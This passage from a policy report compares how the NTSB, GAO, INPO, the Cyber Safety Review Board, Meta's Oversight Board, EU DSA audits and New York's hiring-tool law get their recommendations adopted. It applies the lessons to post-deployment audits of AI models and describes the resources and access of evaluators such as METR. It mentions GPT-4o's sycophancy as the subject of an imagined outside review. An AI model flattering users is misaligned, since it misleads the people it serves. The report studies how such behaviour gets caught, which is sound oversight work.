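The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill when Congress left for its August recess, and Homendy complained that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). On 17 November negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already have to carry ADS-B Out. The rules for military aircraft were still in dispute (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They remained in dispute in early December, when the Army, under pressure from lawmakers and the NTSB, postponed its plan to resume training flights near the airport (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

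The ROTOR Act gave operators until the end of 2031 and let light private aircraft use cheaper equipment such as portable receivers, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). If the final law keeps that date, full compliance will come 23 years after the board's first request, and it took 67 deaths to get Congress this far. A recommendation tracker alone probably won't get AI auditors' advice adopted any faster when it costs this much to follow.

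### Chemical plants, federal agencies and nuclear reactors

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and is modelled on the NTSB. It can't fine anyone, and its conclusions can't be used in lawsuits for damages. By about 2020 it had issued more than 800 recommendations and closed over 80% of them, but a recommendation can be closed even if the recipient refused it.

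The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) best-known failure to get a recommendation adopted concerns combustible dust. In 2006 the CSB reported that 281 dust fires and explosions had killed 119 workers between 1980 and 2005, and it urged the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to write a standard for general industry. A dust explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery killed 14 more people in 2008. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009, the CSB voted in 2013 to call OSHA's response unacceptable, and OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017. OSHA had the legal power to issue the standard and the deaths were on the public record, but the standard would have imposed costs on thousands of workplaces.

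The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks how many of each year's recommendations agencies have implemented four years later. In fiscal year 2024 it reported a rate of 70%, down from 75% the year before. Because the denominator includes every recommendation from one year, GAO can't raise the rate by leaving awkward ones open. The rate is therefore a better measure for this purpose than the NTSB's 90%, and its being lower doesn't show a worse record.

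GAO has advantages that a voluntary auditor lacks. Agencies must give it records and report in writing to Congress, which sets their budgets, on what they did about its recommendations. GAO also writes to department heads each year about the recommendations it considers most urgent, and an AI auditor could do the same at almost no cost.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

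INPO's record is hard to judge because outsiders can't see its recommendations. US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which is consistent with much better management. But the regulator also became stricter over that period, and operators had strong commercial reasons to keep their plants running.

The case of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that confidential criticism has limits. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left the following year. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who recounts the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's peer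 pressure works partly because the NRC's regulatory power backs it.

An AI version of INPO would appeal to companies because their secrets would stay within the industry. But AI companies compete more directly than reactor operators do, and every reactor operator knew that an accident at any plant could shut down all the plants. AI companies may come to feel the same about a serious accident. Their insurers would also have reason to care about the grades only if the companies bought a lot of insurance against the relevant harms.

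### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which the US government set up in 2022 under a 2021 executive order to study major security failures. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members came from government agencies and private companies. Like the NTSB, it did not punish anyone, but it lacked the NTSB's subpoena power. The department asked Congress to give the board that power, but Congress did not do so.

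In 2023 the US Cyber Safety Review Board began reviewing a break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained a key that let them forge logins, and used it to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several board members worked for Microsoft's competitors, and the deputy chair, a Google executive, did not take part in the review.

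Microsoft cooperated. The board's report, published in April 2024, blamed "a cascade of avoidable errors" and judged the company's security culture inadequate. The review also led Microsoft to correct its public account of the hack. In September 2023 the company had published its explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It later concluded that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. That was an achievement for a body that could not compel an answer, though it may have been due more to Microsoft's situation than to the strength of voluntary reviews, because the US government was both the victim and a very large customer.

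The board made 25 recommendations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted all 16 that applied to it, four addressed to Microsoft alone and 12 to all cloud providers. Microsoft said it would tie part of senior executives' pay to security, and later said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to the work.

Nobody outside the company has graded those promises as the NTSB grades the FAA's. The CSRB had no comparable public tracker, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members, along with those of its other advisory committees. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. The CSRB was created by executive order, so the government could end it with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress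 because it exists under a statute. A contract between an auditor and an AI company is a weaker basis than either, unless it obliges the company to keep responding to recommendations after the auditor has left.

### What stands behind the advice

These bodies all lack the power to punish, but their recipients face very different pressures from elsewhere.

| Body | Main recipients | Who could compel them | Record |
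|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Regulators, states, companies, trade groups | Regulators can bind companies; Congress can bind regulators | In 2025, closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable |
| CSB | Regulators, companies, standards bodies | Regulators can bind companies | Over 80% closed by about 2020, refusals included |
| GAO | Federal agencies | Congress, through laws and budgets | 70% adopted within four years |
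| INPO | Nuclear plant operators | The NRC can shut a plant; the insurer can raise premiums | Confidential |
| CSRB | Cloud companies, federal agencies | For the companies, mostly nobody | Microsoft says it accepted all 16 that applied to it |

The NTSB can send its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into rules for every airline. When a voluntary auditor makes recommendations to an AI company, only the company can act on them, and if it refuses, the auditor has no other body to turn to unless a legislature creates one.

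Sending recommendations through a regulator does not make adoption more likely, though, at least by the board's own grades. The FAA accounted for 6 of the NTSB's 12 unacceptable closures in 2025, while other recipients had 104 acceptable closures and 6 unacceptable ones. One reason other recipients do well is that the board tends to ask less of them. The Passenger Vessel Association, for example, closed its recommendation by telling its members about a fire on a dinner boat. The advantage of a regulator is that airlines have to obey an FAA rule even after the public has lost interest, whereas a company that adopts a recommendation voluntarily can drop it later.

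### Whether costly advice stalls

The simple adoption model earlier in the report predicts that a company will refuse costly advice even if everyone is watching. The Washington case mostly fits. The FAA quickly closed a helicopter route, drew new ones and gave supervisors tools for assessing risk, but equipment for thousands of aircraft stalled. The FAA also would not commit to requiring a newer collision-avoidance system, and it referred a recommendation about how it sets controllers' pay grades to its existing bargaining process. The dust standard also fits the prediction.

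A slow response from a regulator is not necessarily a refusal, because expensive recommendations usually require a new rule, which takes years even when the regulator is enthusiastic. The FAA also argued that it made little sense to write an ADS-B rule while Congress was deciding what the rule should say. Airlines, private pilots and the armed forces, rather than the FAA, would pay for most of the equipment, and the Pentagon's objection helped defeat the ROTOR Act. In an AI company, the same people would decide whether to accept a recommendation and pay for carrying it out, which might make refusals faster and easier to explain.

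Recipients also adopted some expensive recommendations. Fewer landings at Reagan National cost airlines money, but the FAA imposed the limit soon after the crash, when keeping the old rate would have been very hard to defend. If Microsoft's account is right, its response to the CSRB was expensive too. Both recipients were under intense scrutiny from people whose good opinion they needed. That fits the model, in which refusing can do enough damage to outweigh the cost of complying. An ordinary audit of a chatbot, with no disaster behind it, would rarely produce so much pressure.

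The model is less accurate for recommendations that are cheap to adopt, which it predicts recipients will adopt with or without a tracker. In 2025 the FAA refused three recommendations concerning changes to its regulations or certification requirements, as one would expect, but it also refused two that required only guidance or a notice to inspectors. For one of those two, A-21-49, the FAA had already sent its staff a bulletin about the accident and considered the matter finished, while the NTSB objected that the bulletin left out the point about airlines going through major changes. The two bodies disagreed about whether the FAA had already done what the NTSB wanted, and cost had little to do with the refusal.

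AI auditors should expect many disputes like that one. A company that has run some sycophancy test will say that it tests for sycophancy, and the auditor will say that the test is the wrong one. Specific wording in the recommendations would prevent some of these disputes. It would also help if the auditor and the company each recorded an estimate of the cost when the recommendation was issued. The NTSB's statuses don't record cost, so anyone testing whether expensive recommendations stall has to guess afterwards which ones were expensive, already knowing which ones failed.

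## What happened to recommendations made to online platforms and employers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often tells its Oversight Board that it has already done what the Board recommends. Meta set up the Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. Users can appeal to the Board over Meta's decision to remove a post or leave one up, and Meta has agreed to follow the Board's ruling on that post. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies and systems. Meta can refuse these, but it has promised to answer each one publicly within 60 days.

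The auditor in a voluntary review of an AI company would be in much the same position, since the company would be paying and nobody could make it act. Facebook's civil rights audit, which ended in 2020, had even less backing, because Facebook had not promised to reply to each recommendation. The EU and New York City have since passed laws that require audits and carry fines, so their experience helps show what legal force adds.

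### How the Oversight Board grades Meta

*Burden of Proof*, a 2024 article by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's staff, describes how the Board learned to check Meta's response to its recommendations. In its first year, the Board noted only whether Meta said it agreed, and did not check whether Meta had understood a recommendation or what it did next. In 2021 the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its rules as a whole during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to report on its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, which was a different subject. The article attributes the misunderstanding to communication that was only in writing and a recommendation that combined several requests without defining success.

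The Board now offers to explain its recommendations to Meta after a decision, asks for one change at a time, and states what evidence would count as success. It grades Meta's replies and actions separately. A reply is "comprehensive" if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timetable and commits to something concrete. Meta can raise the grade later by filling in what was missing, which gives it a reason to keep sending information. Of Meta's first replies, 53% got the middle grade because they had no timetable.

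The Oversight Board requires proof when it grades implementation. The table compares the shares that Shiffman and colleagues give for December 2023 with the counts up to August 2025 in the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Status | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Done, with published proof | 17% | 60 (19%) |
| Partly done, with published proof | 10% | 47 (15%) |
| In progress | 33% | 89 (28%) |
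| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 19% | 47 (15%) |
| Declined after a feasibility study | 5% | 12 (4%) |
| Declined, ignored or reframed | 15% | 60 (19%) |

The Board reports that 74% of its recommendations are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, existing practice, though the counts in its own table come to 77%. Meta has fully implemented 19% and shown proof. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, though exploring feasibility can take years.

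By August 2025, Meta had wholly or partly carried out 154 of the Board's recommendations, or said it had. The Board had no published proof for 47 of them, or 31%, down from about 41% in December 2023. This share is a rough measure of how often Meta and the Board disagree about whether a recommendation has been carried out. Missing proof doesn't show that Meta was wrong, since the Board sets a high bar and Meta sometimes withholds data for privacy reasons.

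Meta assigns its own status labels, and it can mark a recommendation "complete" when it has carried out only part of it. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for researchers to follow public posts. The Board asked Meta to make sure that the replacement, the Content Library, was at least as good. The test was a survey in which at least 75% of the researchers, journalists and civil society groups using the Content Library said they could reasonably continue their work. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation complete, citing its log of product updates and continuing talks with users, but did not mention a survey.

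CrowdTangle had also been one of the Board's few ways to check on Meta without asking it for data. After the Board advised Meta to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei"), Meta said it had done so but sent no evidence. Board staff searched CrowdTangle and found nearly 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after the decision, but no significant change in Facebook's public groups and pages. An AI auditor who plans to check compliance through the company's own interface could lose access in the same way, so the audit contract should guarantee access for the follow-up too.

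### What Meta declines

Meta rarely refuses a recommendation outright. Its public list of replies, *Oversight Board recommendations*, includes 38 dated from late July 2025 to early June 2026. Meta accepted six recommendations in full and 13 in part, said it was already doing five, and was still assessing the feasibility of 13. It refused only the recommendation to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It had earlier refused to publish its list of the organisations and people it considers dangerous.

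Of the recommendations the Board could verify by December 2023, 51% concerned the wording of Meta's policies, which is easy for Meta to change and for outsiders to check. 29% concerned enforcement, meaning how moderators and automated systems apply the policies, and 20% concerned what Meta tells the public. Enforcement accounted for 47% of the recommendations still in progress. Changing enforcement involves several product teams, and only internal data can show whether Meta has done it.

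Companies can also narrow a labor-intensive request before accepting it. In 2021 Meta removed a picture of Indigenous art that referred to unmarked graves at a Canadian residential school, because its systems had mistaken it for hate speech. The Board asked Meta to test how accurately it handled art and testimony about human rights abuses. Meta had no ready sample of such posts, and its specialists would have had to label them by hand. After 13 months it instead sent the Board its precision for hate speech overall (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules), which it called "consistently very high". If Meta removed a million posts and 95% of the removals were correct, it could be wrong about every post of Indigenous art among them, say, 1,000, without noticeably changing the overall figure.

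AI auditors should expect the same substitution. A company asked to test whether its chatbot flatters people in a mental health crisis could easily report an average flattery score across all conversations instead.

Staff time doesn't fully explain why some recommendations aren't adopted. In 2025 the Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy, which Meta had rewritten that January. Deleting a word takes no engineering, yet Meta still listed the request as "assessing feasibility" in June 2026. The obstacle was probably political. In the simple model of adoption used earlier, the cost of adopting would have to include the anger of people who prefer things as they are.

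### Whether the changes helped

The Oversight Board has done more than most advisers to examine how its recommendations affected users. Meta labelled AI-generated content after a Board decision, and Facebook users viewed labelled content more than 360 million times over 29 days in October 2024. In mid-2024, Meta answered groups it trusts to flag urgent harm within five days in 81% of cases, up from 69% two years earlier, even though the groups were sending four times as much material.

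Nearly all of these numbers come from Meta, and few have a comparison group. After Meta relaxed its ban on some uses of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's own team found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. But the later period in its comparison began in October 2024, days after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader Hassan Nasrallah, and the war alone could have made the word more common.

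In another case, Meta improved a filter that had been removing posts about breast cancer symptoms as nudity, and reported that 2,500 posts in 30 days had gone to human review instead of being removed automatically. The Board asked how many breast cancer posts Meta had removed in total, but Meta didn't provide the figure. Its data retention rules also prevented it from counting the posts saved from removal over the two years since the change. An AI auditor could avoid this problem by agreeing with the company on which records to keep when it makes a recommendation, and by taking a measurement before anything changes.

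The Board's survival also depends on Meta. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes the latest extension of Meta's funding, for an amount the Board did not disclose. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, calls the Board a body that "exists at the whim of its creator". Meta can't take back money it has already paid into the Board's trust, however. An AI company could similarly pay for several years of follow-up before the auditor publishes anything.

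### Facebook's civil rights audit

Before the Board existed, Facebook commissioned an audit with weaker follow-up, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the two-year audit from May 2018 with lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax. Facebook assigned three employees to support them full-time and more than 15 others part-time. It had not committed to publishing the results, but did so after pressure from advocates.

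*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) examined only the main Facebook app and its effects in the United States, not Instagram or WhatsApp. The auditors couldn't see how other companies operated, so they couldn't say whether Facebook was better or worse than its competitors. Although they had two years, they covered some subjects in less depth because they ran out of time.

The auditors credit Facebook with a wider ban on voter suppression, a new policy against interference in the census, and a promise to hire a vice president for civil rights. They also wanted Facebook to apply its voter suppression rules to posts by President Trump about postal voting, but it left the posts up. Nor did it ban praise of white nationalism that did not use the phrase itself, or make the specific commitments on algorithmic bias that the auditors asked for.

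Facebook hired the vice president, Roy Austin, in 2021, although the Los Angeles Times (2020) had noted that no formal system held the company to the audit's suggestions. The auditors had praised as progress Facebook's targets for more people of colour in leadership and for spending with minority-owned suppliers. But in January 2025 Meta told staff that it was ending its representation goals and its supplier diversity programme, according to an internal memo published by Axios. A public tracker might not have prevented that, but it would have listed the recommendations as open again.

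A company can meet a legally binding commitment without achieving its aim. The audit also counted a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups as progress, because it stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code. Meta's own software still chose which users saw each ad, and in 2022 the company agreed with the US Justice Department to reduce the resulting skew. Meta built a system that did this, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery (2025)* found that, while the system met the settlement's terms, it showed the ads to fewer people and raised advertisers' costs.

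The settlement measured impressions, which count each showing of an ad. If 1,000 impressions go to 500 people twice each, the mix of men and women can be perfect, but half as many people hear about the job as if each person had seen the ad once. The evaluation recommends measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad. It also found that splitting an advertiser's budget between groups gave better results. An AI auditor who writes a precise test into a recommendation, as the Oversight Board does, also risks the company satisfying the test and doing nothing more.

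### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes audits mandatory for the same company and its competitors. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year, at their own expense. They must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor judges whether the platform meets its legal obligations and, if the opinion isn't positive, recommends specific measures and a timeframe.

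The platform then has a month to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and set out any alternative measures. The public can read both reports, minus confidential passages, within about three months of the audit. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. Refusing a recommendation with reasons is lawful, so the fine is for the underlying breach, which the audit makes easier to find.

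The platform chooses and pays its auditor, although the auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In Gujarat, where companies also chose and paid their auditors, the auditors mostly reported that their clients were within pollution limits. The first platform auditors were more critical. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells this kind of work, counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms audited in the first year. But one failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion, so the count doesn't distinguish a platform that failed one obligation from one that failed all of them.

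A harsh verdict can also rest on weak testing. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Academic critics compared how selected reports handled three rules on algorithms, covering profiling of minors, transparency of recommendations, and ads that use sensitive data. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They want auditors to simulate users, for example by opening accounts as 15-year-olds, browsing as teenagers do, and recording which ads appear. This method needs only black-box access and produces evidence that doesn't depend on the platform's description of its system.

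According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X responded to its first audit by hiring a new auditor, the accounting firm BDO, instead of working towards the first auditor's recommendations. Changing auditors is legal, but this suggests another weakness, because X chose who would carry out the next year's audit, which is the main outside check on whether it followed those recommendations.

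Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG, report that the second round of audits covered 23 services and that the Commission issued its first major fine, €120 million, to X in 2025. The audits may have added evidence to the case against X, but the Commission had opened it in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

The implementation reports include enough information to count how many recommendations platforms accepted, refused or disputed. But the Act doesn't require anyone to grade each reply publicly, the way the NTSB does with its closure statuses, so a platform's own account of its progress can go unchallenged until the next audit.

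### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers many small decisions by thousands of employers. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

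The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is that group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require recommendations, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. But publishing it gives evidence to anyone considering a lawsuit, since US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

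Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

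The city agency responsible for enforcement relied mostly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so complaints were unlikely to be a good guide to non-compliance. The agency also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

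Frontier AI companies are too few and too well known to hide in this way, but they could still decide which of their systems an audit rule covers. If a rule let the developer decide whether an internal model counts as "deployed", outsiders would not know how to interpret a missing report. A public list of every system, with a reason for each exemption, would solve most of this problem.

### The four arrangements compared

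| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Tracking | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Public data, plus what Meta agrees to share | Recommendations, and replies within 60 days | Board grades each reply and each action | None | 19% fully and 15% partly done with proof by August 2025 |
| Civil rights audit | Facebook staff and policies; US and main app only | Three reports, after outside pressure | No formal system | None | Several new policies, some later dropped; no independent count |
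| Digital Services Act | Data, premises and answers, by law | Yearly audit and implementation reports | Platform's own report, then the next audit | Up to 6% of turnover, for breaking the Act | 18 of 19 platforms got a negative or qualified opinion in the first round; no overall count of advice adopted |
| Local Law 144 | Employer's or vendor's data on who was selected | Summary of the audit | None; enforcement mostly follows complaints | Up to $1,500 per violation | 18 of 391 employers had a published audit |

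The last column measures something different in every row, so it can't be used to rank the four by how well they work. The Oversight Board's figure covers advice that a company followed, the European one obligations that platforms failed to meet, and the New York one whether a document exists. The recipients also differ in size, and none of the four has a comparison group. Still, New York's experience establishes that a legal penalty achieves little when nobody looks for violations, and Meta's establishes that a company will carry out some advice without any penalty.

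Meta allows the most direct comparison, because it answers to both the Board and the EU. In 2021 the Board asked it to publish how many accounts and pages it restricts, with the reasons, by region and country. In its report on late 2025, Meta marked that recommendation complete and cited its transparency reports under the Digital Services Act, which cover EU member states. It responded similarly to a request for figures on government demands to remove posts, also citing a report on Türkiye. Meta describes both responses as partial implementation. The Board had asked for worldwide figures, and no law required Meta to publish them for most countries outside the EU.

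## Who the auditors are: surveys, interviews and staffing figures

No single profession teaches everything a post-deployment review requires. The outside review of GPT-4o's sycophancy imagined earlier would need model testers, an expert on vulnerable users and someone to read company documents. It would also need an investigator to interview the staff who approved the update and compare their accounts with the emails, and a lawyer to settle what the team could see and publish. If the failure were a break-in by an AI agent, the team would need security specialists as well.

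Nobody seems to have counted the people who are able and willing to audit deployed AI models. The closest source is a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms in fields such as hiring, credit and social media.

### The field in 2022

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey, Raji and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work had some connection with auditing algorithms. They sent a survey to contacts at every organisation, received 152 replies and held ten interviews with leaders in the field. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit. Many of the rest were researchers or advocates, so the list of 438 is a poor guide to how many audits the field could carry out.

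The survey distinguishes auditors by their relationship to the company. A first-party auditor is on its staff, a second-party auditor works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor has no obligation to it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has tested their unreleased models under nondisclosure agreements, so that work was not really third-party by this definition. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system. No first-party auditor reported this problem. These percentages are based on at most 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

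Most of the auditors did statistical work. Seventy-seven percent said they assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, and the same share assessed its training data. About half (51%) looked at the company and the engineering process behind the system. Fewer than 40% tested how well the system withstood deliberate attack or examined protections for whistleblowers. If these answers reflect the auditors' skills, the field was short of people who could reconstruct a bad release decision or investigate a break-in.

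Auditors ranked companies' refusal to be audited and the cost of audits as the two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees blamed the companies' lawyers, who they said preferred not to know about discrimination because knowledge could create liability. This supports the case for protecting companies that submit to audits, since here the fear of lawsuits stops audits before they begin. But it is the auditors' account of the lawyers' motives, and auditors have an interest in finding more clients.

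When asked what they lacked, 43 auditors cited power more often than access. Of these, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 could not require changes before deployment. Only ten lacked access to the people who built or ran the system. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of this size, the true figure for the 65% could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

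Costanza-Chock and colleagues also found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that a company did not make. This suggests that refusal is a common experience among auditors, but it doesn't show what share of recommendations companies refuse. An auditor who had seen 29 of 30 recommendations adopted would belong to the 80%, and many NTSB investigators would too if they were counted on the same measure.

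Of the respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only when they face public pressure, a finding that bears directly on reviews without penalties. Auditors rarely added to that pressure by publishing their results. Although 82% favoured publishing at least some documentation, when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link, only four provided one to any results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so.

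Among auditors and non-auditors combined, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, but they split over whether to cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. Their next priorities were telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them and setting up a system for reporting harm. Accrediting auditors came near the bottom of 13 options, alongside certifying systems and creating a central oversight body, although Raji's other work proposes both accreditation and an oversight board. Self-interest may partly explain these preferences, because mandatory audits bring auditors more clients and accreditation could exclude some auditors. But respondents could also rank an option low without opposing it.

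Most respondents worked in the United States, Britain or the EU, and the researchers contacted people only in English. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it covers people who might have gone on to audit chatbots, some of whom have since moved on to other work.

### Auditors under New York's hiring law

New York's Local Law 144 very quickly created a small market for audits. *Code & conduct* (Groves 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with about 15 auditors and other experts who worked under the law or knew how it was drafted.

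The calculations in a bias audit were simple, and auditors struggled mainly to get the data. Many employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity. One assumed that applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. Some auditors guessed sex or ethnicity from applicants' names, which the law forbids. When the software vendor held the data, an auditor might have to press the vendor for it, and one former auditor described the vendor as the only adversary. An AI company has far better logs than a typical employer but can be just as reluctant to share them. A review team therefore needs someone who can negotiate, a skill that technical hiring tests don't measure.

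The firms also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared employers for an audit, some carried it out, some advised employers on improving their results, and some certified other firms' audits. One interviewee, whose firm only did preparation, thought auditors should not give any advice, which would rule out recommendations. A less strict rule would probably be enough. An auditor could recommend that OpenAI test every update for sycophancy, but should not be paid to build the test and then judge it a year later.

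Some employers commissioned audits and then decided not to publish them. An interviewee with experience at a vendor said that everyone was afraid of publishing a ratio below 0.8 because it would invite a lawsuit. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall, and outsiders can't use them to estimate how many audits took place or what a typical one found. An AI audit contract could avoid this by setting the terms of publication before anyone knows the result.

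Groves reports that, according to auditors, the law led some companies to adopt broader good practice on AI. These auditors sell audits, and no one interviewed the employers to check the claim.

### What the companies say about access

AI companies have also described this relationship. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades developers on safety and sends them a questionnaire. In 2025 it asked them about outside testing of their models before release. The table shows the answers from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

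| Question | Zhipu AI | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it commission outside tests? | Yes, but it would not name the testers | Yes, from METR, Apollo Research and others | No |
| Longest continuous access | Over three weeks | Over two weeks | – |
| Limit on queries | None | Higher than for the public, but capped | – |
| Deepest access | Filters switched off | Versions without safety training or filters | – |
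| Who approved publication? | Depended on the tester; some needed no approval | OpenAI, for findings from before release | – |

The question asked about the longest access any tester had, so other testers had the same or less. AEF-1 suggests at least four working weeks. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that some of them now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they soon hit.

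OpenAI said it sometimes paid testers, though never on condition of particular findings. It kept the final say over what its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include, but said that evaluators who independently test a model after release may publish without its approval. A post-deployment auditor can therefore get either freedom to publish or deep access fairly easily, but has to negotiate to get both.

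Zhipu's answers are harder to use. The company ticked "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned tests, but added that it "intends" to share its model with evaluators. It would not name them, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they really had three weeks.

More companies now reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Five took part in the December 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine replied for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not (Axios, 2026, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), and they received the four lowest scores. The connection is partly circular, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 things the institute grades. Still, an average of the replies would describe the more cooperative half of the industry.

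In one of the more useful answers in 2026, Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release and had not mentioned them in its published summary. Only an auditor with access to the change history could determine whether the changes were minor. The published table repeats this reply, including Google's model name, in OpenAI's column, presumably because of an editing mistake.

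### Money and people in 2026

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. The 189 on the 2022 list were a much looser group, so the lower number doesn't mean the field has shrunk.

METR is among the best-funded auditors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that it received $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubles this to get $142 million a year, but donors often promise money for several years at once, so METR's annual budget is probably much smaller. METR's website says that its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it accepts no money from AI companies or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. It does accept large amounts of free use of their models. Protos also relays an allegation, which it has not verified,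 that some of METR's funding traces back to an Anthropic shareholder. Whether or not this is true, an audit report should disclose when one of the auditor's donors owns shares in the company under review.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Six METR researchers now have employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If all six companies that signed the September accord wanted a team of that size, METR would need 36 researchers, 11 more than the technical staff it lists.

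Smaller evaluators may be short of money as well as people. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work, since they need a viable business model. Security testing is especially expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version of one hard test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1–2 million, more than Brundage and colleagues expect a whole basic audit to cost.

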